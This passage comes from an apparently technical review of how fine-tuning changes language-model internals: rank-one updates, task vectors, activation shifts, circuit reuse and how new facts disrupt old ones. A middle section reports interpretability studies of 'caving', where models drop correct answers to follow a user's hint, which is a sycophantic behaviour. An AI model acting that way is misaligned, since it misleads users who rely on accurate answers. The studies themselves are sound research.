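W(I − 2uuᵀ) = W − 2(Wu)uᵀ

This is a rank-one update whose output always lies in a direction W can already produce. *DeLoRA* (2025) gives the corresponding formula for reflecting the output, (I − 2uuᵀ)W = W − 2uuᵀW, where the update −2uuᵀW is also rank-one.

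Training 32 reflections per matrix raised LLaMA-2-7B's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 14.6 to 55.8 per cent. An ordinary low-rank update with about twice as many trained parameters reached 50.2 per cent. Changing only the inputs to existing matrices can therefore be enough to learn a task, but unrestricted fine-tuning need not work this way. In Jain, Lubana and colleagues' artificial-language study of refusals, safety training changed the key matrices mostly in output directions that the original matrices could not produce, so changing only the inputs to those matrices could not have had the same effect.

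Non-linear steps also lose information. Suppose a function after the example layer sets negative numbers to zero. For the inputs (1, −1) and (1, −2), W gives (2, −1) and (2, −2), and the function turns both into (2, 0). W′ gives (2, 1) and (2, 0), which the function leaves unchanged. A wrapper placed after this function would receive (2, 0) in both cases, so it couldn't give two different answers. Changing the input with P would still work, because P acts before the information is lost.

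For any old function f and new function f_new, the conditions are:

- A wrapper exists only if f_new gives the same output for any two inputs that f treats alike.
- A changed input exists only if f can already produce every output of f_new.

The second condition is easy to meet at the output of a language model, since a suitable prompt can get a base model to produce almost any text. The first is also easy to meet if f includes rich intermediate activations. So neither account is very informative unless the added transformation is small or simple, which experiments have to establish.

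### Prompts as weight changes

A prompt can also change a layer's input, and it is possible to write that change as an update to the weights. Suppose that earlier text in a prompt changes the input to a feed-forward layer from z to z + δ. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, prove that the smallest change to the layer's first matrix with the same effect on its output is

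ΔW = (Wδ)zᵀ / ‖z‖²

For z = (1, 0) and δ = (0, 2), this is exactly the update baᵀ from the example. (In a transformer, a further correction is necessary because the original input also bypasses the layer through the residual stream.)

Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, extended the result to the designs of current language models. They removed the prompt from Gemma 3 1B and computed new weights for every token. With sufficiently precise arithmetic, the model generated the same text as it had with the prompt. They caution that this doesn't mean the transformer itself updates its weights this way when it reads a prompt.

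The equivalence holds for only one token at a time. If the prompt also shifted the input (0, 1) by δ, the update baᵀ would not reproduce any of this shift. Fine-tuning has to use the same weights for every token, so in general it can only approximate the effect of a prompt. Dherin and colleagues fitted one fixed update to a set of queries in a one-layer transformer trained on simple regression problems. The more queries they used, up to 100, the better the update worked on new ones. This partly supports the idea that fine-tuning can imitate few-shot prompting, but the setting is much simpler than a language model answering questions.

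### When the update becomes a fixed shift

A rank-one update adds b(a · x) to the layer's output. If a · x is close to the same number c for every input, then

W′x ≈ Wx + cb

and the update acts like a fixed activation shift. In the example, a · x is the first number of the input. The inputs (1, 0), (1, 3) and (1, −5) all receive the same addition, (0, 2). If the first number varies between 0.9 and 1.1, the addition varies only between (0, 1.8) and (0, 2.2), so a fixed vector is a good approximation. If it varies evenly between −1 and 1, the average addition is zero, and a fixed vector would miss the effect completely.

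A rank-one update always adds vectors along the same line, whether or not a · x is constant, so the near-parallel vectors that Wang and colleagues found are not enough to establish a fixed shift.

Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, apply the same reasoning to whole networks. They multiply a task vector by a number s, calculate how fast the activations at one layer change as s increases from zero, and average the result over many inputs. There are two sources of error. The first comes from treating the effect as proportional to s, and its bound grows with s² and the curvature of the network. The second comes from replacing effects that differ between inputs with their average, which gives

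mean squared error ≤ ½L²Q²

Here L is the largest distance between two inputs in the dataset, and Q is the fastest rate at which the effect changes from one input to another. If the effect is the same for every input, Q is zero and averaging introduces no error.

To test the method, Kunda and colleagues trained updates for three writing styles in three language models with about 2 to 7 billion parameters. The table shows how often the models' answers had the intended style, averaged across models and across tests of single and combined styles.

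| Style | Weight updates added (%) | Fixed vectors added (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Elaborate analogies | 74.2 | 20.2 |
| Bullet points | 94.3 | 63.5 |
| Archaic language | 66.1 | 44.2 |
| Average | 78.2 | 42.6 |

Averaging loses less than the comparison suggests, because the weight updates were in every layer and the fixed vectors were applied to only one. Still, with a fixed vector, bullet points and archaic language kept about two-thirds of their effect, while analogies kept just over a quarter. An analogy has to suit the question, so producing one may depend more on the input. Results for analogies also varied by model, with the fixed vector succeeding 43 per cent of the time in Qwen2.5-VL-3B and almost never in Gemma-4-E2B.

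Shifts that depend on the input can come much closer to fine-tuning. In *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026) trained such shifts at the output of each transformer block and came, on average, within 0.2 to 0.9 per cent of full fine-tuning's accuracy. They also show that, for small changes, altering a feed-forward layer's key matrices has the same form of effect as altering its input. Altering the value matrix adds a term that altering the input doesn't, but a shift after the layer can add that term too.

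The similarity has limits even in simple cases. Suppose a block outputs x + F(x), where F sets negative numbers to zero. Rescaling F gives x + αF(x), while rescaling the whole output gives β(x + F(x)). When x = −1, the first is −1 whatever α is, and the second is −β. Adila and colleagues conclude that weight updates and activation shifts can express different functions, and they found that training both together sometimes worked better than training either alone.

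### Predictions that differ

In a deep network, the three accounts lead to different predictions. Some predictions in the table go slightly beyond what the accounts' proponents state, and "no prediction" means that the account is compatible with either result.

| Test | Wrapper | Task vector | Input alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a few units from the fine-tuned model | The old behaviour returns | No prediction, since the change may be spread out | Access to knowledge gets worse, but the knowledge remains |
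| Look for the old outputs in the activations | A probe can read them at some layer | No prediction | Stored knowledge remains, but the model may no longer compute the old answer to the same prompt |
| Scale the weight change or add another | No prediction | Effects scale and add within a limited range, if the tasks don't interfere | No prediction |
| Give the base model's later layers the fine-tuned model's early-layer states | The old behaviour continues, because the wrapper is missing | No prediction | The new behaviour appears |
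| Fine-tune on knowledge the base model lacks | The model falls back on a related capability, which may fail on new inputs | No prediction, since a weight difference could contain new knowledge | Training teaches little and may disrupt existing knowledge |

The first two tests, pruning and probing, can succeed even when the network has no separate old computation with a wrapper on top, as the small matrix example showed. A stronger test of the wrapper account would change the supposed old output inside the fine-tuned model and check whether the final answer changes according to g. In the counting task from Jain and colleagues, for instance, raising the internal count of a's by two should raise the model's answer by two.

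The third test requires weight disentanglement, which Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found only near the base weights, so failure at large scaling factors wouldn't be evidence against the task vector account. Success wouldn't rule out wrappers, because two wrappers that act on separate parts of the activations can also be added without interfering.

Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, ran an experiment close to the fourth test. They fine-tuned four language models on invented facts about films, such as which actors appeared together, then used the fine-tuned weights at some token positions and the base weights at the others. Unlike patching, this changes how the model processes a token without overwriting the information already there. They counted an answer as correct if the right name was among the model's five most likely next tokens.

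Using the fine-tuned weights only at the first actor's name and the final token before the answer gave nearly the same accuracy as full fine-tuning. Using them everywhere except those two positions reduced accuracy almost to zero. In some cases, either position alone was enough. Using them at every token except the last gave accuracy close to zero in every model except GPT-2 XL, which did much better.

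In most of the models, the base weights could not produce the new answer from changed states at earlier tokens. This goes against what input alignment would suggest, but it isn't decisive, because the experiment separated token positions, not early and late layers. At the final token, the early layers also had their base weights. The facts were also new to the models, whereas input alignment is mainly about access to knowledge they already have. A fairer test would repeat the experiment with facts that the base model gives only when the prompt includes worked examples.

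### Where the accounts part

The disagreement comes down to three questions:

- **Are old circuits kept?** The wrapper account requires the old capability to keep operating beneath the new behaviour. Input alignment requires the circuits that retrieve knowledge to survive, though a changed query may no longer activate them in the same way. A task vector could preserve or overwrite either.
- **Can fine-tuning add knowledge or skill that the base model lacks?** Input alignment implies that it mostly can't. A small wrapper could add a simple operation, such as adding one to a count, but not a large body of facts. The task vector account sets no such limit.
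- **Is the change localised?** A wrapper should occupy a few components after the old computation, and input alignment suggests a change on the way from the query to stored knowledge. A task vector can involve every weight in the network and still combine well with others.

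## Whether fine-tuning builds new circuits or changes how existing ones are used

The wrapper and input alignment accounts both require the base model's circuits to survive fine-tuning. Researchers have tested this by finding the circuit for a task in a base model and looking for it again in fine-tuned versions. Some report that the circuit survives almost intact, while others report that fine-tuning largely replaces it. But some compared attention heads, some compared the connections between components, and some compared single neurons.

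### Entity tracking

Fine-tuning on arithmetic can make a language model better at tasks that involve no numbers. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Shaham and colleagues, 2024) studied one such task in Llama-7B and three fine-tuned versions of it. Each prompt states the contents of seven boxes, for example "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q", and ends with "Box F contains the". The correct next word is "apple". Each statement names the object before the box, so the model can't find the answer by copying what followed "Box F" earlier.

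To find the circuit, they ran the model on a prompt and on a scrambled version of it, then replaced what one component passes to another with its value from the scrambled run. If p is the original probability of the correct word and p′ the probability after the replacement, the connection's score is

(p′ − p) / p

The most negative scores mark the most important connections. After the experimenters removed heads that contributed less than 1 per cent, 72 of the model's 1,024 attention heads remained, in four groups:

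- Structure readers work at the earlier mention of the box's label and collect information from the statement around it.
- Position detectors work at the label in the final question and pick up where in the list the right object stands.
- Position transmitters carry this information to the last token.
- Value fetchers, also at the last token, use it to attend to the correct object and retrieve it.

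The circuit finds an object mainly by its place in the list. When researchers copied the outputs of the position heads from one prompt into another, the model tended to name the object in the copied position.

They then tested the same 72 heads in the fine-tuned models. In each model they replaced the outputs of all other heads with averages and left the feed-forward layers in place.

| Model | Fine-tuning data | Accuracy, whole model (%) | Accuracy, 72 heads only (%) |
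|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | None | 66 | 66 |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 67 | 65 |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic (low-rank update) | 82 | 73 |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic (all weights) | 82 | 72 |

Random sets of 72 heads scored almost zero. In the two arithmetic-trained models, the original circuit did better than the whole Llama-7B model, so fine-tuning improved either the circuit or the inputs it receives. However, the original circuit accounts for only 6 or 7 of the 16 points these models gained, and the rest depends on other heads. When Prakash and colleagues searched for the circuit again in these two models, they found 175 heads, including roughly all of the original 72. The added heads did the same jobs as the original ones, so the researchers describe the mechanism as enhanced rather than new, though the circuit also more than doubled in size.

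To find out which step had improved, Prakash and colleagues gave a fine-tuned model and Llama-7B the same prompt, then copied the outputs of one group of heads at a time from the fine-tuned model into Llama-7B. Copying the position transmitters' outputs raised Llama-7B's accuracy substantially, and copying the value fetchers' outputs raised it to the fine-tuned model's level. The researchers attribute the gain mainly to better handling of position. The transmitter result is the stronger evidence for this, because the value fetchers perform the last step. Their outputs already include every earlier improvement, so copying them would probably close the gap wherever the improvement lay. The copied outputs worked in Llama-7B, which also suggests that fine-tuning did not greatly change how these heads encode information.

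This is closer to input alignment than to a wrapper, since none of it looks like a new function acting on the output of an old one. The transmitters shape the value fetchers' queries, and with better queries they retrieve the right object more often. But the object comes from the prompt rather than from knowledge learned in pre-training, and the study covers only one task in the descendants of one base model.

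### Arithmetic

Llama-7B could already solve two-thirds of the box problems, so fine-tuning had a working mechanism to enhance. In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that developers usually fine-tune a model on tasks it does badly, so they chose tasks of that kind. Full fine-tuning raised the accuracy of Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, from 18.3 to 79.2 per cent on addition and subtraction with numbers up to 300, from 15.7 to 91.5 per cent on continuing number sequences, and from 18.8 to 91.4 per cent on least common multiples.

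Their method scores every connection with a fast approximation to patching. Let e be the activation that passes along an edge, with one value for a problem and another for an altered version of the problem, such as the same numbers with a different operator. The score is

| (e_altered − e_original) · (average gradient of the loss) |

where the gradient is averaged over five points between the two values. The circuit consists of the 5 per cent of edges with the highest scores. To measure change during training, they compared the circuits at n + 1 successive checkpoints:

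change rate = (1/n) Σ (nodes or edges that changed between checkpoints t and t + 1) / (number in the first circuit)

The rate was two to three times as high for edges as for nodes. The pattern held for full fine-tuning and low-rank updates, and in two larger models. Wang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning forms new circuits, mainly by reorganising connections between components that were already involved.

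Part of the difference between nodes and edges may come from how circuits are defined. A node normally counts as part of a circuit if at least one of its edges does, so a node with ten edges in the circuit can lose nine and gain nine others without counting as changed. Edges will therefore tend to change more than nodes even if fine-tuning has no special effect on connections.

The base model's circuits reproduced its behaviour fairly well (at least 70 per cent by the study's measure), but the model's answers were mostly wrong. The study therefore compared a mechanism that usually gets sums wrong with one that usually gets them right, which makes a large difference less surprising than it would be for box-tracking.

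Wang and colleagues also tried to show that the changed edges matter by giving low-rank updates a higher rank in the five layers whose edges had changed most. Accuracy on addition and subtraction up to 300 was 82.7 per cent, compared with 77.5 per cent when they chose the five layers at random. The gap was larger on number sequences (92.2 against 81.7 per cent) and smaller on multiplication and division (96.0 against 95.5 per cent). They list separate learning rates for the chosen layers but not for the random ones, which may account for some of the advantage.

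### A rule for telling reuse from rewiring

Pandere and colleagues, who studied how models respond to statements that contradict what they learned in pre-training, set criteria before looking at the results. They distinguish gating, where the same heads stay important but with different strengths, from rewiring, where a largely new set of heads takes over. Their measure of overlap between two sets A and B is the Jaccard index:

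overlap = (number of items in both A and B) / (number of items in A or B)

Two top-ten lists that share eight heads have an overlap of 8/12, or 0.67. Values above 0.6 count as high and values below 0.3 as low. The rule has four outcomes:

- If heads and edges both overlap highly and behaviour hardly changes, there is nothing to explain.
- If heads and edges both overlap highly and behaviour changes a lot, fine-tuning has only gated the circuit.
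- If heads overlap highly, edges don't, and behaviour changes a lot, fine-tuning has gated the circuit and rewired its edges.
- If neither heads nor edges overlap much and behaviour changes a lot, fine-tuning has rewired the circuit.

A typical prompt states that Lionel Messi plays basketball and then asks the model to complete "Lionel Messi plays the sport of". The table shows how often the models followed the false statement and how much the base and instruction-tuned circuits overlap.

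| Model | Base follows statement (%) | Tuned follows statement (%) | Overlap of heads | Overlap of top 50 edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 67.5 | 26.3 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 64.5 | 22.0 | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 87.0 | 36.9 | 0.82 | 0.54 |

Pandere and colleagues classify all three as gating, though the state of the edges is unclear in Qwen and Gemma. Qwen only just qualifies, with an average overlap of 0.60 (0.67 for heads that favour the statement and 0.54 for heads that favour the model's memory).

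Heads also determine the classification under this rule, so a model that kept every head but replaced every connection between them would still count as gated. The overlap of edges also depends on how many one compares. In Qwen, it is 0.67 for the top 10, 0.39 for the top 50 and 0.35 for the top 1,000.

An overlap of 0.39 means that 28 of the 50 edges are the same. For comparison, Wang and colleagues found that the circuit for addition and subtraction shared 51 of its top 100 edges with the circuit for multiplication and division, a different task. The comparison is rough because the models and settings differ, but two circuits can evidently share about half their top edges without being equivalent.

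Interventions provide better evidence for gating. When Pandere and colleagues disabled the five heads that most favoured the statement, base models followed it 31 to 83 percentage points less often. In the tuned models, which already seldom followed it, the drop was 10 to 34 points. Disabling random heads from the same part of the network had almost no effect. These heads therefore affect whether the models follow the statement both before and after tuning. But the researchers didn't swap activations or weights between the base and tuned models, so they haven't shown what makes the tuned models respond differently.

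The change in behaviour was also narrow. When the same false claim appeared in a short passage with invented supporting details, tuned models followed it 88 to 99 per cent of the time, nearly as often as base models.

### Neurons, and the choice of unit

Comparing single neurons gives almost the opposite result. Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra (2026), in *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search*, compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-3B on three tasks: telling harmful requests from harmless ones, recalling capitals and matching verbs to subjects. For each model and task, they selected the 200 feed-forward neurons whose average activation differed most between two contrasting sets of prompts. Only 8.5 to 29 per cent of the neurons selected in a tuned model were also selected in its base model. This is a Jaccard overlap of 0.04 to 0.17, which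 is low by Pandere and colleagues' thresholds.

The overlap is still far above chance. Llama-3.2-1B has about 131,000 such neurons, so two random sets of 200 would share fewer than one on average, whereas the real sets shared 17 to 39. It is unclear how much of the turnover fine-tuning caused. If many neurons have similar scores near the cut-off, small changes in activation will change which ones make the list. Herring and colleagues selected neurons by how much their activations differed, not by their effect on the output, and they don't report how much the list changes when the same model is given different prompts.

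Circuits can be inconsistent even within a single model, so a low overlap between a base model and its fine-tuned version is hard to interpret without knowing how much two measurements of the same model would differ. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) tracked a measure of component reuse within each task through the pre-training of OLMo-2-1B. For addition, reuse was only 7 to 19 per cent during most of the first stage. A later stage on curated data raised reuse for one task and lowered it for another.

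Even so, the choice of unit explains much of the disagreement, and an overlap score means little unless it is clear what has to stay the same. An attention head contains several matrices, and it can remain in a circuit while its queries, its connections and the neurons it influences all change. Fine-tuning would never replace anything if the unit were the whole network, and full fine-tuning would preserve almost nothing if the unit were the exact value of each weight.

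Overlap also doesn't show whether the shared neurons do the same job in both models. Herring and colleagues report that intervening on the selected neurons changed the content of a base model's answers, but changed whether a tuned model refused. A better test is whether a component taken from one model does the same job in another. The position transmitters in the box-tracking models passed such a test.

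### The heads behind several biases

Gupta and colleagues used exchanges between models much more widely to study caving, where a model abandons a correct answer after a hint. They used four kinds of hint, which researchers usually treat as separate biases: a user's suggestion, an invented earlier reply attributed to the model, an irrelevant fact about a wrong option, and a worked example that gives the same question a wrong answer.

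In three instruction-tuned models, resetting the outputs of eight attention heads to their values without the hint reversed 69 to 92 per cent of the changed answers across all four kinds of hint. Resetting random sets of eight reversed at most 8 per cent. When the experimenters chose the heads using three kinds of hint and tested them on the fourth, resetting them still reversed 60 to 98 per cent of the changed answers in the two models they tried, further evidence that the kinds of hint share heads. In Qwen-2.5-14B, though, resetting the best eight heads reversed only 44 per cent, so the mechanism is spread across more heads in that model.

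If fine-tuning built caving into these heads, restoring their base weights should reduce it. Gupta and colleagues copied the base model's query and output weights for six such heads into Tulu-3-8B, a fine-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B. The model caved on 80 per cent of the test prompts before the change and 81 to 82 per cent after it. In Gemma-2-2b, the rate fell from 100 per cent to between 95 and 99 per cent.

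Copying the first 12 layers of the fine-tuned Tulu model into its base model raised caving from 21 to 90 per cent. This amounts to adding part of Tulu's own task vector to the base model, so it doesn't test whether the vector is reusable.

The experiment on the six heads shows that the difference between the models doesn't lie in those heads' query and output weights. Fine-tuning may still have changed the heads' inputs, because a copied head receives them from the fine-tuned layers before it.

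### Prompt format and assistant training

Fine-tuning appears to create caving in some test formats but not others. The table gives caving rates on questions that both versions of a model answered correctly without a hint.

| Model | Plain text, base (%) | Plain text, tuned (%) | Chat format, base (%) | Chat format, tuned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 70.5 | 25.1 | 2.0 | 37.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75.1 | 58.4 | 0.0 | 47.5 |
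| Qwen-2.5-7B | 50.8 | 19.3 | 45.9 | 14.5 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 33.1 | 43.0 | 19.4 | 77.4 |

In chat format, Gemma and Llama seem to have acquired the bias from fine-tuning. In plain text, which both the base and tuned versions can process, fine-tuning reduced it. The chat comparison uses only 51 questions for Gemma and 40 for Llama, because their base versions could answer so few in that format. Pandere and colleagues avoided this problem by giving all their models plain text, but their results may not describe how the tuned models behave in ordinary chat.

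The earlier experiment showed that training on about 200 ordinary assistant examples is enough to produce caving in chat format. The examples don't have to be conversational. After training on 200 examples of code, the Llama base model caved on 81 to 91 per cent of the test prompts, and the eight heads found in Meta's instruction-tuned Llama reversed 37 to 58 per cent of the resulting changes.

Gupta and colleagues then looked for an even simpler change. They took the fine-tuned Tulu model's average activation at the last token of prompts without hints, subtracted the base model's average, and added the difference to the base model at one layer. With this change, the base model chose the hinted option 87 per cent of the time on 120 other prompts. The fine-tuned model chose it 78 per cent of the time, and the base model with a random direction added chose it 18 per cent of the time.

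Adding one direction can therefore reproduce the tendency to follow hints, as the fixed-shift view predicts, but it doesn't reproduce the rest of what fine-tuning did. Without a hint, the base model with the direction added answered 40 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 79 per cent for the fine-tuned model. These rates count every prompt, including questions the model couldn't answer anyway, and 45 of the 120 prompts shared a question with those used to compute the direction.

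The part of the shift that produces caving seems to depend on the kind of prompt, which counts against a single shift for all inputs. On general prompts, fine-tuning moved the activations in a direction similar to the one for multiple-choice questions (cosine similarity of about 0.7). But adding the direction from general prompts to the base model produced caving only 28 per cent of the time.

### Exchanging attention patterns

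The developers of Tulu-3 and OLMo-2 published checkpoints from each stage of training, so Gupta and colleagues could isolate the last stage, reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check. They measured how much a hint raises the probability of the wrong option. This effect increased during reinforcement learning in 12 of 13 comparisons, and 11 of the increases were statistically significant. The exception was the 70-billion-parameter Tulu model, where reinforcement learning had changed the weights 45 times less than in the 8-billion-parameter one.

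To find the cause, they ran each checkpoint with the other's attention patterns in six middle layers, just before the first heads that attend mainly to the hinted letter. Everything else still used the checkpoint's own weights. If S is the effect of the hint, the share of the difference that a swap transfers is

M = (S with swap − S without swap) / (S of the other checkpoint − S without swap)

An M of 1 means the checkpoint now responds to hints exactly as strongly as the other one does. The experimenters also exchanged the queries, keys and values separately. Each table cell gives M for both directions of the exchange.

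| Exchanged in six layers | Tulu-3-8B | OLMo-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Attention patterns | 0.72, 0.73 | 0.61, 0.62 |
| Queries | 0.50, 0.46 | 0.57, 0.54 |
| Keys | 0.45, 0.35 | 0.22, 0.24 |
| Values | 0.38, 0.33 | 0.21, 0.28 |

(The rows for queries, keys and values needn't add up to the first, since each measures what one exchange can do alone.)

Queries accounted for the largest share of the effect in both models. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to have had more effect on where these layers attend than on what they retrieve. In Tulu, adding one fixed vector to the queries in each of the six layers worked as well as swapping the queries. In OLMo, adding the fixed vectors reproduced less than half of the effect of the swap.

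The study gives some support to each account of fine-tuning. The heads existed before fine-tuning, as the wrapper account requires for an old capability, but fine-tuning acts on their input and not on their output. That fits input alignment better, as does the finding that assistant training links the chat format to a mechanism that already worked in plain text. The single direction and the fixed query vector support an activation shift, at least for one kind of prompt. The study provides the least evidence about task vectors, because it did not include transferring a weight change to a model trained for something else.

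### Predictions that failed

Gupta and colleagues wrote down criteria for many of their tests beforehand, in a project log without external timestamps, and report 13 that they didn't meet. The most important required the six middle layers to transfer more than twice as much as any control set of layers in the attention swap. In Tulu, two random sets transferred 63 to 74 per cent of the difference, about as much as the middle layers did. Both sets included the layer with the head that has the strongest effect on the answer. The team then drew 20 new random sets without this layer for each model, and all of them transferred less than 30 per cent. The inclusion of this layer is a reasonable explanation for the high transfer, but they arrived at it after seeing the results on the same questions.

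Other failures were smaller. One test scaled each checkpoint's attention to the hint to match the other's, instead of swapping attention patterns. The criterion was a transfer of at least 60 per cent in all four cases, but one reached only 51 per cent. The researchers also expected exchanging values to transfer less than 30 per cent, but in Tulu it transferred at least that much. They expected the fixed query vector to transfer at least 30 per cent, but in OLMo it transferred less. These failures weaken the claim that reinforcement learning acted on a narrow part of the network, though they have little bearing on whether the heads existed beforehand.

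Relying on multiple-choice questions is a more serious limit. When the models answered freely, restoring the circuit's heads reversed 15.6 per cent of the changed answers in Gemma-2-2b. In Llama-3.1-8B it reversed 7.1 per cent, barely more than the best random set. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their heads may overlap with heads that select the letter of an answer. If so, part of what survives fine-tuning is a general mechanism for picking an option, which would be unsurprising to find in a base model. The swaps also used only 57 and 54 questions, in one pair of checkpoints from each model family. Gupta and colleagues claim only that fine-tuning didn't build the circuit they identified, and allow that it may have changed these heads and other parts of the model.

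### Reuse after training, and prediction before it

Pandere and colleagues studied tuning that made models trust a short statement in the prompt less. Training with the opposite aim also seems to use existing heads. In *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, Gupta and Gupta (2026) trained nine versions of one checkpoint to rely more on evidence in the prompt. Before training, they estimated a direction in the checkpoint's activations that corresponds to this reliance. Supervised training on conflicting evidence increased this reliance moderately, and DPO brought it close to the maximum on prompts like those in its training data. Reinforcement learning had little effect on it, even though the rewarded score went up.

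The models trained with supervised learning and DPO largely used the same attention heads as the starting checkpoint. Subtracting the direction suppressed the gains from both methods, but this is weak evidence about where the gains came from. If a model needs the direction to use evidence at all, removing it would undo any improvement, including one that relied on new components. Adding the direction to the starting checkpoint is more informative, and it recovered 35 per cent of DPO's gain at a strength that passed the researchers' checks for side effects. The other 65 per cent could come from using the same heads more strongly or selectively, or from something the training added.

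Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, are more pessimistic about using circuits to guide training. Some methods first locate the components responsible for a behaviour and then update only those. Chen and colleagues argue that a circuit found in the current weights will soon be out of date as training changes them, so it can't reliably show which components to update. They also argue that the apparent success of existing methods is partly an illusion.

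This is compatible with old circuits surviving. All 72 box-tracking heads in Llama-7B remained useful after training on arithmetic, but mapping them beforehand wouldn't have shown which hundred or so other heads would join them. Wang and colleagues' method of giving more capacity to certain layers doesn't solve this problem either, because it chooses the layers by comparing the circuits before and after fine-tuning. A developer therefore has to fine-tune the model once to find out which layers should get more capacity.

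## Whether fine-tuning can add knowledge or skills that the base model lacked

A fine-tuned model can reuse its old circuits and still learn something new with them. This matters most for the input alignment account, which implies that fine-tuning adds little knowledge or skill. The evidence is clearer for facts than for skills, since a model has to store facts one by one but may be able to build skills from parts it already has.

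### The superficial alignment hypothesis

In 2023, Chunting Zhou and colleagues proposed that a language model learns almost everything it knows and can do in pre-training, and that later training as an assistant teaches it which format to use with people. They called this the superficial alignment hypothesis. To support it, they turned a base model into a strong instruction follower with only 1,000 examples. Bill Yuchen Lin and colleagues soon added evidence that assistant training changes only a few of the tokens a model chooses. They also got a base model to follow instructions with a well-designed prompt and no further training.

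Neither result settles the question. A few changed tokens can change a whole answer, because the model generates each token based on the ones before it. The hypothesis also has no definition of "knowledge" or "capabilities". Some critics took it to mean that a model should need only a few examples to reach its best performance, and showed that many tasks require more.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace the undefined terms with a length. For a task T, a target score δ and a model with weights θ, they define

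C(T_δ | θ) = length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T when it can use θ

In these terms, the hypothesis is that many tasks that would otherwise need a long program need only a short one if the program can use a pre-trained model.

No procedure can find the shortest program in general, so the researchers wrote many programs and measured their lengths, which gives upper bounds on the shortest length. Some programs contained a prompt, some contained training data for fine-tuning the model before it answered, and some contained a finished low-rank update. The programs stored text compressed using the model's predictions. A token to which the model gives probability p takes about −log₂ p bits, so a token with probability 1/2 takes one bit and a token with probability 1/1,024 takes ten. Text to which the base model already gives high probability therefore adds few bits to a program.

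Some of the programs were tiny. Without adaptation, the three base models solved between 2.6 and 29.6 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems. A 545-byte program raised the largest model's score to 72.2 per cent, and one of about 150 kilobytes raised it to 78.4 per cent. That model was Olmo3-32B. For Olmo3-7B, a 499-byte program raised a standard score for English-to-French translation from 22.6 to 34.4.

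At the other extreme, the 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3 reached its best mathematics score only with a program of about 6.2 gigabytes, roughly the size of a complete new set of weights. This bound is probably loose, because the largest training set in the study takes up about 4 megabytes and a program can repeat the training instead of storing the new weights.

The researchers then compared base models with the versions their developers had fully fine-tuned. The base version of Olmo3-7B needed about 625 kilobytes to reach its best score in mathematics and 3 megabytes for following instructions. The fine-tuned version improved little beyond about 1.25 kilobytes. Vergara-Browne and colleagues describe this as a collapse in complexity. In their account, pre-training makes a good score possible, and after fine-tuning the model needs very little further information to reach it. One reason may be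 that the developers had included training data for both tests.

Fine-tuning also raised the best scores. SmolLM3's rose from 58.4 to 82.8 per cent in mathematics. No program of any length built on the base model came close to 82.8 per cent, so fine-tuning did more than shorten the program needed to reach a score the base model could already achieve.

The estimates limit new knowledge more tightly than new skill. A program of 545 bytes can't contain thousands of facts, so any facts the adapted model uses must come from the base model, as the input alignment account holds. But 545 bytes can state a new rule, such as "count the a's and add one", so a short program is as compatible with a wrapper as with input alignment. A task vector's size is a poor guide to how much information it contains, since a difference of 3 billion numbers can come from a few megabytes of data.

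### How new facts disturb old ones

Gekhman and colleagues found in 2024 that fine-tuning a model on facts it doesn't know makes it hallucinate more, or state more falsehoods as if they were true. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, looked for the reason in a small transformer trained on invented biographies. Each gave six facts about a person, such as their birthplace, university and employer. The test biographies used wordings the model had not seen for that person, so it couldn't rely on memorised sentences.

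When the experimenters fine-tuned the model on new people, its knowledge of the original ones collapsed within a few hundred steps, while it learned very little about the new ones. It learned the new facts only after much longer training. The collapse was worse when there were more new people. Mixing in biographies of the original people helped the model recover some of its old knowledge but did not prevent the initial drop. Fine-tuning on a subset of the original people caused no such damage, so further training alone does not explain the collapse.

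Learning is difficult partly because the model starts with confident wrong guesses about people it has never encountered, and training has to undo these first. To find out where the damage occurs, Zucchet and colleagues looked at the attention patterns and found them very stable, so the heads that look up a name were evidently still attending to the right places. They then trained a network with one hidden layer and no attention on a simple recall task, and saw the same rapid forgetting and slow learning. They conclude that changes in the feed-forward memories are the main cause.

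The key-value formula for feed-forward layers shows how such damage can arise. Let c(x) = f(x · Kᵀ) be the coefficients with which an input x activates the memories. Suppose that one training step on a new person x′ changes only the values V, with learning rate η, and that g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. The output for an old person x then changes by

−η [c(x) · c(x′)] g

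This is zero only if the two sets of coefficients are orthogonal, for instance because the two names activate no memories in common. That is unlikely, because Geva and colleagues found that a typical input activates hundreds of memories in each layer.

The model eventually learned facts about the new people, so a strict version of input alignment, in which fine-tuning can't add facts, is false. Nief and colleagues' models also learned invented facts about films. But a short fine-tuning run would make the strict version look true, because the model loses old facts before it gains new ones. The result also counts against the wrapper account, since the old capability did not survive intact beneath the new one. In terms of task vectors, the collapse is a failure of weight disentanglement, because a weight change learned from one group of people altered the model's outputs for another. The severity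 of the effect in large models is less certain, because this model had only 44 million parameters outside its token vectors and was trained only on biographies.

### Removing unfamiliar facts from the training data

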